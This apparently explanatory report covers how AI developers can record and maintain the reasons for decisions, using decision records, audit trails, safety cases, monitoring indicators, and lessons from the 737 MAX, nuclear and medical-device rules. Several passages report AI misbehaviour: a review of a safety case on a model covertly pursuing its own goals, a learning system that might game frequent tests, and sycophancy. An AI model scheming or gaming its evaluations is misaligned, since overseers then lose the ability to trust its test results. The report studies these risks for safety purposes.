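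The pace of model releases makes auditing difficult. According to a figure cited by Gomez and colleagues, developers were releasing a major model roughly every 110 days. An annual audit would therefore cover about three releases at once, and staff would have to remember discussions from many months earlier. More frequent audits would take more staff time. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, with a chief auditor on the company's staff and outside specialists, partly because the company could then keep its most sensitive information among employees. The public would benefit less directly from any of these designs, since internal auditors report to the board and the company would decide whether to publish anything.

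Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical development work in one place, a state it calls "eyes on everything", and to have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles. If it does, an auditor could learn from the logs that an engineer had switched off a failing test an hour before a launch, but would probably still have to ask the engineer why.

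## How can reasons be recorded and kept valid as a system changes?

A log includes an engineer's reason for switching off a test only if the engineer enters it, and even a good reason can stop being valid when the system or its users change. Planners, software teams and safety engineers have developed several ways to record reasons. Some methods document one decision at a time, while others link many decisions in a single argument that a system is safe.

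Suppose a company runs a chat service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day. At release, its filter stops 99 per cent of them, so 100 get through, which is within the company's limit of 150.

Suppose engineers replace the filter with a faster one that stops only 98 per cent of harmful requests. It lets 200 through every day but still passes the release test, which requires 97 per cent. The company chose that figure when the service received 5,000 harmful requests a day, and a 97 per cent filter would have let 150 through. Traffic has since grown, and nobody has changed the test.

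Suppose instead that the company keeps its original filter and traffic doubles. The filter still stops 99 per cent of harmful requests, but 200 of the 20,000 get through, although nobody has changed the system.

At 10,000 harmful requests a day, a filter has to stop at least 98.5 per cent to stay within the limit. A filter that stops 99 per cent stays within the limit at up to 15,000 requests a day. A good record of the company's reasons would contain these figures, or at least enough information to work them out.

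### Recording one decision

One of the older methods is the issue-based information system, which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel devised around 1970 for debates about planning and policy. As Brandes (2026) explains in *Record Sufficiency*, participants write down each issue, the positions people take on it, and the arguments for and against each position.

Here the issue is whether to replace the filter. One position is to install the faster filter, because customers would get quicker replies. The argument against it is that more harmful requests would get through. Somebody who reads this two years later can see which alternative the team rejected and why. The method provides a place to record objections, but somebody still has to think of them. If nobody at the meeting works out 2 per cent of 10,000, the record will leave out the problem, even if the discussion was sensible.

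Software teams have a shorter format, the architecture decision record, which Michael Nygard described in a 2011 blog post. It has four parts, and for the faster filter they might read:

- **Context:** The current filter delays every reply.
- **Decision:** Replace it with the faster filter.
- **Status:** Accepted. Supersedes record 14.
- **Consequences:** Replies arrive sooner. The filter stops 98 per cent of harmful requests instead of 99, which still passes the release test.

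Teams keep superseded records, so a reviewer can read in record 14 why the company chose the original filter. If record 14 mentions the limit of 150 and the 10,000 requests a day, the reviewer can see that the replacement breaks the limit. But when traffic doubles, nobody makes a decision, so nobody writes a new record, and record 14 stays marked "accepted" even though its reasoning no longer holds.

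### Ten questions

Both formats suit a team that may later revisit its own choice. Brandes, an independent researcher, points out that neither has a place to record which authority or rule settled a matter, what limits the resulting approval has, or how someone else could challenge it. These gaps matter more when people outside the team have to rely on the decision.

Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader who has only the record and the items it cites explain the decision, work out what it covers, repeat it as far as possible, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses, and defends each question by imagining a record that answers only the other nine and showing that a reader could not use it in one of the four ways.

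Here is how the company might have answered them when it approved the faster filter.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The engineering team proposed that the faster filter was ready for all users. |
| Why was this not already settled? | The filter is faster than the old one but misses more. |
| What material did the decision use? | A test in which the filter stopped 98 per cent of harmful requests, and a log showing 10,000 such requests a day. |
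| Who or what decided? | The head of product safety. |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | A filter must stop at least 97 per cent. This one stopped 98. |
| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | Approved for the whole service until the next filter change. |
| What does the approval not establish? | That the filter will stop new kinds of attack. |
| What has to stay true? | The service receives no more than 5,000 harmful requests a day, the figure behind the 97 per cent rule. |
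| Can someone repeat the decision? | They can rerun the test, but not the judgement that faster replies were worth the extra misses. |
| Where, and on what grounds, can someone challenge it? | Any employee can ask the safety team for a new review if the test or traffic figures are wrong. |

This record makes it easy to see that the approval was a mistake. The approval depends on a maximum of 5,000 harmful requests a day, but the log shows 10,000. The head of product safety had both figures but didn't compare them.

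A record can be good even when the decision it describes was bad. Brandes distinguishes the merits of a decision, meaning whether it was right, from three properties of its record. Conformance covers what a computer can check from the record alone, such as whether every answer is filled in and the dates make sense. Adequacy is whether the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity is whether the answers are true, which nobody can establish without evidence from outside the record.

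To find out how many defects a computer can catch, Brandes invented three records. They concerned a disputed label in a dataset, the release of an image for an advertising campaign, and a change in a clinical-trial registry. Brandes then made 164 copies, each with a single defect, and checked them against the format's schema, a machine-readable description of the parts a record must have.

| Damage | Copies | Rejected by the schema |
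|---|---|---|
| A required part deleted | 51 | 51 |
| An answer emptied | 60 | 0 |
| A field needed for that type of decision deleted | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts made inconsistent | 30 | 0 |

Three further checks caught the other 113 copies, but Brandes had written those checks to catch exactly these kinds of damage. Brandes acknowledges that the totals don't show how many defects the checks would find in real records.

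The schema accepted a record in which all 19 fields that should answer the ten questions were blank. Brandes had distributed five example records with the format. These passed all four checks, yet they used the same words to describe how to challenge a decision, whether it concerned a dataset label or a piece of software. A busy team could easily write something just as generic, such as "conditions may change" under what has to stay true. The computer would accept it, but later readers would not learn that traffic mattered.

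Another of Brandes's test records, similar to the filter approval, contains an invented decision about a clinical trial. The decision applied a rule that treated certain changes to a trial as important if they came after enrolment had begun. But the change was made before the study started, and the record included both dates. The record passed every check because the checks don't apply the rule, though a reader who applied it would find the error.

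Brandes doesn't propose a record for every event. If nothing was unsettled, as when the company moves the same filter to a new server, an ordinary log is enough. Otherwise the person who decides should write the record at the time, and one of the checks flags any record made more than 24 hours later. (A false timestamp would get past it.)

For the original filter, a good record would state that the approval holds for up to 15,000 harmful requests a day. If traffic doubled, anyone who opened the record would see that the approval had lapsed, but nobody would have a particular reason to open it.

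### What an audit trail adds

The chat company could also keep the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose, which combines automatic entries with human approvals. Small pieces of code called emitters add the automatic entries whenever a training run ends, a configuration changes or a filter blocks something. Each entry identifies the model, dataset or deployment it concerns, so an auditor can retrieve one filter's history in chronological order.

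The file is append-only, so people can add entries but not edit old ones, and its chain of fingerprints is meant to reveal any edits. In the simplest version, however, someone who could rewrite the whole file could also recompute every later fingerprint, and the program would not detect the change. They could also delete the most recent entries. Ojewale and colleagues allow for digital signatures and for timestamps from an outside service, which would make such tampering much harder.

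For the faster filter, the trail would contain a test result of 98 per cent, an approval and a configuration change, in that order. Companies could also set rules for the trail. For high-risk systems, Ojewale and colleagues suggest requiring an approval before any deployment finishes, a rule the faster filter would satisfy. An auditor could find the exact hour when the company began to miss twice as many harmful requests, but would recognise this as a problem only if the file included the limit of 150, for instance as a condition of the original approval.

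The automatic entries can also be misleading. After the company changes the filter, the number of blocked requests falls from 9,900 a day to 9,800, which looks like ordinary variation. When traffic doubles, the number rises to 19,800, and a manager might conclude that the filter has improved. Neither number includes the harmful requests that the filter missed. The company would have to estimate those by having people, or another model, review a sample of the requests the filter let through.

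Ojewale and colleagues built a prototype of the trail as a small Python library. It connects to common tools for training and serving models, and a developer can add the training part with a few lines of code. The prototype shows that automatic events and human approvals can be recorded in one file without much new engineering, and that a simple program can check the chain.

The prototype covers only part of the design and leaves out confidentiality. The log published with it came from example components, not from a working company, so it can't show whether staff would write useful reasons or whether auditors would find problems faster. Ojewale and colleagues suggest studies of developers and auditors. They also expect that a busy system could produce millions of entries, which people could examine only with software that summarises them and picks out anomalies.

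### How a safety case connects the reasons

An auditor who reads the trail still has to work out which entries depend on each other. In a safety case, the developer states these dependencies. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in goal structuring notation, with the main claim at the top, smaller supporting claims below it, and the evidence for them at the bottom. They can also attach assumptions to any part of the argument.

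The chat company's main claim would be that no more than 150 harmful requests get through each day. Two smaller claims would support it: the filter stops at least 98.5 per cent of harmful requests, and the service receives no more than 10,000 of them a day. The evidence would be the filter's test results and the traffic logs.

Drawing this tree could expose the faulty release test before anybody changed the filter. A filter that stops 97 per cent of 10,000 requests lets 300 through, so passing the test doesn't support the main claim. Somebody reading the decision records separately might find each one reasonable and miss this problem.

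A more realistic argument needs many more claims. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Its developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and bans repeat offenders. Testers then try to get past these protections, and a mathematical model estimates the risk from the time they need.

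The main claim is that this risk stays below a threshold. It depends on smaller claims such as these:

- The test requests resemble what real attackers would ask.
- The testers are more skilled than the inexperienced attackers in question.
- The protections in the test are no stronger than the ones in use.
- The developer will keep the protections in place and effective.

If the developer installed a weaker filter after the test, the claim about the strength of the protections would fail, even if every result in the test report was correct. The developer would have to test the new combination before relying on the old argument.

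Clymer and colleagues also include rules for what happens after release. The developer keeps testing, looks for new attacks in the places where attackers trade them, and has to respond before the estimated risk passes the threshold. Their example allows one month for the response, so the developer forecasts the risk at least a month ahead. (They chose the month only for illustration.)

The same approach would help with rising traffic. If the chat company's harmful requests grew by 10 per cent a month, about 146 a day would get through after four months and 161 after five. The figure would still look acceptable in the fourth month, so the company would need to forecast a month ahead to know that it had to act.

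### Dynamic safety cases

A static safety case can list the right assumptions and still go unread when they stop being true. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015) proposed a safety case that engineers keep current throughout a system's life. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes how to link its claims and assumptions to indicators. An indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and a period, such as "no more than 150 in a day". When a measurement crosses its threshold, the software flags the claim that depends on it.

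Here is the chat company's argument with an indicator for each claim.

| Claim | At release | After the faster filter | After traffic doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 150 harmful requests get through a day | 100 | 200, flagged | 200, flagged |
| The filter stops at least 98.5 per cent | 99 per cent | 98 per cent, flagged | 99 per cent |
| The service receives no more than 10,000 harmful requests a day | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000, flagged |

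The total is the same after both failures, but the flags indicate different causes. When traffic doubles, staff can see that the filter works as well as before and that they need to deal with the extra demand. The traffic indicator is deliberately set to go off early, since the original filter could handle 15,000. This would give staff time to decide whether the safety margin was large enough.

Denney and Pai use the term "practical drift" for changes within a system that gradually reduce its safety margin. Operators relax a protection to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. Denney and Pai compare this to drivers who exceed the speed limit to keep up with other cars. Replacing the filter to get quicker replies is an example of practical drift. The doubling of traffic happens outside the system, so it is drift in the operating environment.

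In one worked example, which uses illustrative figures, a neural network steers an aircraft along a runway, and a backup disconnects the network if the network's position estimates become unreliable. The backup worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75 per cent. Operators then let the network run for longer before disconnecting it, so that aircraft would clear the runway sooner, and the backup worked in 6 of the next 10 runs. Adding the old and new results gives 30 successes out of 42, or about 71 per cent.

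Denney and Pai put this figure into a model of how accidents happen, together with a new estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. The estimated probability of leaving the side of the runway rose from 1.6 in 100,000 to 2.4 in 100,000, which was still in the "low" risk category, so a manager who looked only at the category would have seen no change. When operators also delayed the emergency brakes, the estimate reached 24 in 100,000, which was 15 times the original figure and above the acceptable level. Calculating the risk this way can reveal a problem before an aircraft leaves the runway.

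Combining old and new test results is risky when the change to a system is large. The runway backup worked in only 60 per cent of the new runs, but the combined figure barely moved because there were more old tests. If the chat company had tried its old filter on 10,000 test requests and its new one on 2,000, the combined results might show 98.8 per cent stopped, which implies about 117 harmful requests getting through a day. The company would then conclude that it was comfortably within its limit. When it replaces a filter, it should restart the count using only tests of the new one.

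### Choosing what to monitor

An indicator is useful only if its threshold is well chosen. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) examines how UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, uses indicators. Under the standard, a breached indicator means that the claim attached to it is false, but a claim can also be false when its indicator has not been breached. If the chat company used the 97 per cent from its release test as the threshold, the faster filter would never breach it.

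Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the indicators as well. One check is for cases where a high-level claim has failed while every indicator below it still looks fine. If the chat company hadn't thought to monitor traffic, it might see 200 harmful requests getting through while the filter still stopped 99 per cent. Staff would then know that their argument was missing something, and could add an indicator for traffic.

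UL 4600 also requires developers to use some indicators that can warn of trouble before it causes harm, as the traffic figure does here, and not only indicators that count past incidents. When developers update the software, they must consider whether the indicators need to change too. Somebody following this rule would at least have had an occasion to ask where the 97 per cent came from.

Once an indicator has gone off, developers can revise the safety case, restrict how people use the system, or change the system itself. The chat company could bring back the old filter or restrict access to some subjects. It could also raise the limit, but it would then need a new reason why 200 was acceptable. Ratiu and colleagues list several objections to their own approach, including that a warning may come too late and that a large safety case has more claims than anyone can monitor.

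Software also has to combine the results for different claims. In the presentation slides *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) colour each claim green, orange or red. Under their strict rule, a claim turns red as soon as one of its supporting claims does. Under a more permissive rule, it doesn't turn red as long as another supporting claim is still green. The chat company's main claim depends on both the filter and the traffic staying within bounds, so the company should use the strict rule. Under the permissive rule, the main claim wouldn't turn red after the change of filter, because the traffic would still be within bounds.

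Other tools calculate which parts of an argument to check again after a change. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes one that always repeats the checks a change directly affects, and repeats the others only if those results change. For the faster filter, it would repeat the filter test, get 98 per cent instead of 99, and then recheck the main claim. But the process starts when somebody updates the system or its requirements, so the doubled traffic would not trigger it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes an approach that fills this gap by monitoring assumptions while the system runs.

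Automation will matter more as AI agents take on more of the work. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that agents may change code, prompts and tools too quickly for people to maintain an assurance argument by hand. Software can keep up with the flags, but somebody still has to decide whether quicker replies are worth a higher limit and record the reason.

### The criticism of AI safety cases

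Engineers in other industries have used safety cases for decades, and some of them think AI developers have adopted the name without enough of the practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues this in detail. (Habli also co-wrote the 2015 paper on dynamic safety cases.) In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing the system and maintain it until they retire the system. The paper argues that AI safety cases are mostly explanations, written around the time of release, of why tests found no dangerous behaviour.

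They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of that work. A developer that begins its safety argument at release may leave out most of these decisions, including why it chose certain training data or a training method that made the model harder to monitor. It also risks producing what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision the company has already made.

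Feakins and colleagues would start the chat service's safety case before release and first try to remove the danger, whereas a case started at release would naturally begin with the filter. The company could have left the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that a request the filter missed would do less harm. If it considered this and decided against it, the safety case should give the reason and name the person who accepted the remaining risk.

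The criticism applies more strongly to these early decisions than to what happens after release, since the example from Clymer and colleagues includes continued testing and a deadline for responding. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI safety cases involve monitoring after release and that some recent work briefly discusses development. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases during training provides some of what they want.

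*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, with limited contact with the company. They praised it as unusually explicit, but couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as a research exercise.

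The reviewers also wanted to know how long the argument would stay valid. According to the model's documentation, when a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that any other model it develops before the next regular test will too. The reviewers objected that some of the abilities in question make a product more useful, so the company is trying to improve them. They recommended that the safety case state what behaviour would make it invalid. The EU's Code of Practice now requires its signatories to do something similar.

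Other reviews suggest that this part of AI safety cases was still undeveloped in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise that it "may" update its safety cases if monitoring makes this necessary, and asks for more detail about when an update would be necessary. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves for future work how indicators collected after release should change confidence in an argument.

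### When the system learns during use

All of these methods assume that a system stays the same until somebody changes it. Most language models fit this assumption. They may look up documents or recall earlier conversations, but their weights don't change until the developer trains a new version. Evaluators can test that version, and staff can record why they released it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model's weights changed continually during use. Its example is a coding assistant that learns whenever a programmer accepts or corrects a suggestion. Some programmers object when it refuses a request, many for legitimate reasons, and it gradually learns to refuse less. After six months, the original safety test no longer describes the assistant, even though nobody has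 attacked it or decided to relax its rules.

According to the January 2026 post, learning of this kind had not yet reached frontier models at scale. The post also described strong commercial pressure for it, since customers want a system that stops repeating mistakes they have already corrected.

Suppose the chat company's filter updated itself every day using complaints from users who said it had blocked them unfairly, and each update lowered the share of harmful requests it stops by 0.01 percentage points. With 10,000 harmful requests a day, each update would let one more through per day. The fiftieth update would bring the daily total to 150, and the fifty-first would push it over the limit.

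A dynamic safety case would flag the fifty-first update. But that update did no more damage than any of the others, and there is no better reason to demand a justification for it than for the first. The company could write a decision record for every update, but each record would give the same purpose, learning from complaints, and correctly note that the effect was tiny.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several partial remedies. Developers could log what the system learned from, or keep its learning components separate from its safety components. They could also limit how far the system may drift from the version they tested, and retest it when it passes that limit. But a system that learns from all its interactions may learn to do well on the tests if it is tested often. Researchers might instead check after each batch of updates whether the internal mechanisms behind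 refusals are still intact, though the initiative describes the tools for this as immature.

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) proposes that software that reconfigures itself should produce new evidence that it will remain safe after each adaptation. This is easier when the software moves between distinct configurations that engineers can check. A learning model may have no natural point where one version ends and the next begins.

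The chat company can still give reasons for letting the filter learn, for the complaints it may learn from, and for the point at which learning has to stop. Any of the methods above could document these decisions. If somebody asks why the filter began to let through a particular kind of request in June, the company may be able to show the complaints that led to the change, but it can't give a reason for it because nobody decided to make it.

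## What happened when other industries required records of reasons?

For decades, aircraft makers, nuclear plant operators and medical device companies have had to document and justify design changes. In the United States, the rules differ by industry on which changes need approval beforehand and how much of the reasoning a regulator sees.

| | Airliners | Nuclear plants | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
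| Which changes need approval first | Changes to the certified design, though company staff can give much of the approval on the regulator's behalf | Changes that meet any of eight criteria | Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers them |
| What the company must justify | That the changed parts, and the parts they affect, comply with the rules | That the change doesn't need approval | That the changed device still meets its requirements |
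| Who reviews the reasons | The regulator and its delegates inside the company | The plant, then inspectors | The company, then inspectors |

### How the 737 MAX outgrew its safety assessment

A manufacturer that modifies an airliner can ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to amend the existing certificate instead of issuing a new one. It must then reassess only the parts it changed and the parts those changes affect. Its engineers also rate how serious each possible failure would be, and failures rated more serious require more analysis and stronger protection. The FAA delegates much of the checking to authorised representatives employed by the manufacturer. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House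 Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, the pilot's control column didn't resist as smoothly as FAA rules require. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. At first MCAS could act only at high speed in unusual manoeuvres and move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

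Boeing's files give a clear purpose for both versions, but its justification depended on how quickly pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing assumed four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would move a little over 1 degree in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. After the redesign, a single activation could continue for about nine seconds. (The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so 2.5 degrees there is not four times as dangerous as 0.6 degrees at high speed.)

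The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an assessment by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found no studies supporting the guidance and cited research in which airline pilots took much longer to respond.

In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the failure and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should give the failure that rating, since some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough. Boeing kept the lower rating of "hazardous", reasoning that trained pilots would respond in time. It repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had sent it to the FAA. Michael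 Teal, the chief project engineer who approved MCAS, told the committee that he hadn't known about the result. He also hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor at a time or that it could activate repeatedly.

Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight lower still, as "major". The Indonesian accident investigators, quoted by AirInsight, concluded that because of this rating, Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis. They also found that Boeing hadn't tested the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations in a simulator, AirlineRatings reported.

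Boeing staff questioned the design. In December 2015, an authorised representative asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled against the system, an engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim, but did not think this was a safety issue. Participants in a meeting two days later decided that no redesign was necessary. Boeing later told the FAA that it had judged repeated activations to be no worse than one. It had recorded this reason at the time in an email summarising the meeting, but the reason was "not documented in formal certification" records, which a regulator would check.

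Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS and its wider operating range, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in flight tests. The Department of Transportation's inspector general confirmed part of this. According to Courthouse News, FAA employees involved in the flight tests knew about the changes, while certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across several documents and had not updated some of them after the redesign. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, but important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files.

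Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Minutes from 2013 record a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's leaders had approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed hadn't heard about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. When Congress asked about the omission in 2019, Boeing's chief executive said the company had wanted to give pilots only useful information. Investigators could compare that explanation with the reason recorded in the 2013 minutes.

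In October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed after false readings from a single sensor on each caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, it was January 2019, between the crashes, before several FAA certification engineers got a full picture of how MCAS worked. Even then, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. Two senior Republicans on the House committee said the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed re-evaluation, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*.

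The rule did not require anyone to reassess the sensors that MCAS depended on, because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviewers also examine the parts of an aircraft that affect the changed parts.

The records did little to prevent the crashes, because the people with authority to stop the design either didn't see the relevant ones or didn't act on them. They did help afterwards, when the House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages and could trace objections to particular engineers and dates. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors, but the pressure on reviewers continued. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the simulator tests the FAA ran during recertification to check the failed assumption about pilot reaction times.

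A decision can also become expensive to reverse before anyone reviews it. Boeing removed a copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning, and had built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. FAA specialists rejected the change in February 2019, but FAA managers overruled them a week later, after Boeing appealed. One FAA official told the House committee's staff that the finished wings let Boeing argue it would lose millions of dollars if it had to scrap them.

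### Nuclear plants that no longer matched their documents

A US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report that describes its equipment, its procedures and the accidents that its engineers have analysed. Under a federal rule known as 10 CFR 50.59, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* reproduces, the plant can make some changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It needs approval if a change alters the technical specifications in its licence, or would do any of the following:

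- Cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident in the report.
- Cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in important safety equipment.
- Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result.
- Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material.
- Depart from the report's method of evaluating safety.

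The plant first determines whether the rule applies, then screens the change to see whether it affects anything relevant in the report. If it does, staff evaluate it against the criteria. Suppose the report assumes that operators will close a valve within ten minutes of an alarm, an assumption similar to Boeing's four seconds. If a new procedure would take them twelve minutes, staff would have to work out whether the extra two minutes could make an accident worse, because the rule treats assumed operator actions and response times as part of the plant's documented procedures.

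If the plant concludes that it doesn't need approval, it must write down why. It sends the NRC a short description of each change and a summary of the evaluation at least every 24 months. It keeps records of changes to the facility until its licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years. Under guidance from the NRC (2001), each evaluation must also take into account all changes made since the last update to the safety report, so a plant can't treat each in a series of small changes as if it were the first.

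The rule does not require the plant to say why it wanted the change. A later engineer could learn why a slower procedure was safe enough, but perhaps not why the plant wanted it. The plant also evaluates its own changes, according to an NRC staff paper (1997), so a mistaken evaluation may go uncorrected until an inspector happens to read it.

In the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that some nuclear plants no longer matched their design basis, meaning the functions their equipment had to perform and the limits it had to stay within. The best-known case was Millstone in Connecticut. When refuelling Millstone's first reactor, the operator, Northeast Utilities, routinely moved the whole core into the spent fuel pool, although the plant's safety analysis treated moving about a third of it as the normal case. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, noticed the mismatch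 in 1992 and took it to the NRC in 1995 after years of arguing with managers.

By the spring of 1996, all three of Millstone's reactors were shut down. The NRC refused to let them restart until the company had shown that the plant matched its documents. That October, the agency required operators across the country to explain under oath how they knew that their plants matched their design basis.

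Repairing the record was slow because staff had to compare drawings and procedures with the installed equipment and redo calculations that were missing or out of date. For each mismatch, they had to decide whether to fix the plant, correct the document or ask the NRC for approval. The NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to have an independent team check the results. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the company permanently closed the oldest.

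Rule 50.59 was more than thirty years old by then, and its requirement to write evaluations had not kept the documents accurate. But Galatis could identify the problem because the company's practice contradicted an analysis it had committed to in writing. This is better evidence for keeping records than anything in the 737 MAX case, because someone used a record to find a hazard before it caused an accident. The industry and the NRC both generally considered the rule effective at controlling changes, though neither could compare these plants with similar ones that had no such rule.

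The dispute also showed that plants and regulators read the rule differently. Under the old wording, even a tiny increase in the chance of an accident could require approval. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) clarified which changes need an evaluation and revised the criteria, which now allow a minimal increase without approval. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting plants use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, plants with an acceptable programme for checking their methods could also change some methods that previously needed NRC review.

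### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Since 1997, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required makers of most higher-risk medical devices to document their design work. The FDA called the collected records the design history file until 2 February 2026, when its rules incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, that calls a similar collection the design and development file. This file contains or refers to the device's requirements, test results, design reviews and records of later changes.

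Before making a change, the company must determine how much it would affect the device's function, performance, usability and safety. It must also consider the effect on devices customers already have and on its earlier risk analysis. Staff then review, test and approve the change as appropriate. These steps should produce a justification and a list of known risks, but the standard doesn't expressly require the company to record why it wanted the change.

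Many medical devices reach the US market after the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company must make a new submission if a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it decides a change doesn't require one, FDA guidance advises it to document why. Inspectors can read that explanation later, but the public usually can't. The 2026 rules also ended an exemption that had kept companies' internal audit reports out of routine inspections.

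This system is awkward for AI software that a company intends to retrain regularly, because each new version might need a submission. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes before the company makes them. Under FDA guidance, such a plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

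Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new types of scanner. The protocol could require each version to detect at least 90 per cent of the strokes in a separate test set, without raising more false alarms than the current version. If a new version detects 93 per cent and meets the other conditions, the company can release it without another submission. The plan wouldn't cover releasing a version that detects only 88 per cent, or adding tumour detection, which would be a new use.

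The company has to justify its test and threshold before it sees the results, so it can't lower the threshold to 85 per cent after a disappointing test and still rely on the original authorisation. It also has to explain the purpose of the planned changes in advance, which the nuclear rule doesn't require. But a plan that measures only missed strokes and false alarms would not detect, for example, that the new version is too slow to be useful in an emergency.

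The FDA introduced design records because it had studied recalls from 1983 to 1989 and attributed about 44 per cent of the quality problems behind them to design errors that better controls might have prevented. This finding is evidence that bad designs caused harm, but it does not show that the records later reduced that harm. The FDA has authorised the newer plans for a growing number of devices, but an authorisation shows only that it found the plan acceptable. To judge whether the plans work, researchers would need to know how many updates failed their tests and how well the released versions performed in hospitals.

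### What would carry over to AI

The nuclear rule on cumulative changes would suit AI well. If the company that retrained its internal model daily in February had to evaluate each change together with all those since January, it would have to consider the more capable model those changes had produced.

Some of the nuclear criteria also fit AI decisions. When BankGPT's bank stops having a loan officer check each mortgage approval, unsuitable advice becomes more harmful even if it is no more common. A criterion about the consequences of a malfunction would therefore require approval for the change. Replacing the bank's test conversations with easier ones would be a departure from its method of evaluation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's advice to examine whatever affects a change would have helped earlier, when the bank edited the assistant's instructions, because that edit depended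 on the officer's check.

Other criteria would be much harder to apply. A nuclear plant compares a change with a list of accidents that engineers have already analysed, and they understand fairly well how its equipment fails. No comparable list exists for a general-purpose chatbot, and such a list would not have included OpenAI's goblins. A criterion about new types of failure could require approval for almost every training run, or for none, depending on how broadly the developer defined a type.

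Predetermined plans would work best for routine retraining with a measurable goal. They would be less useful for a change like OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because the company had no launch test for sycophancy and so would probably not have set a limit for it in the plan. They would also be hard to write for urgent repairs, since a developer can't describe in advance how it will fix a fault it hasn't discovered.

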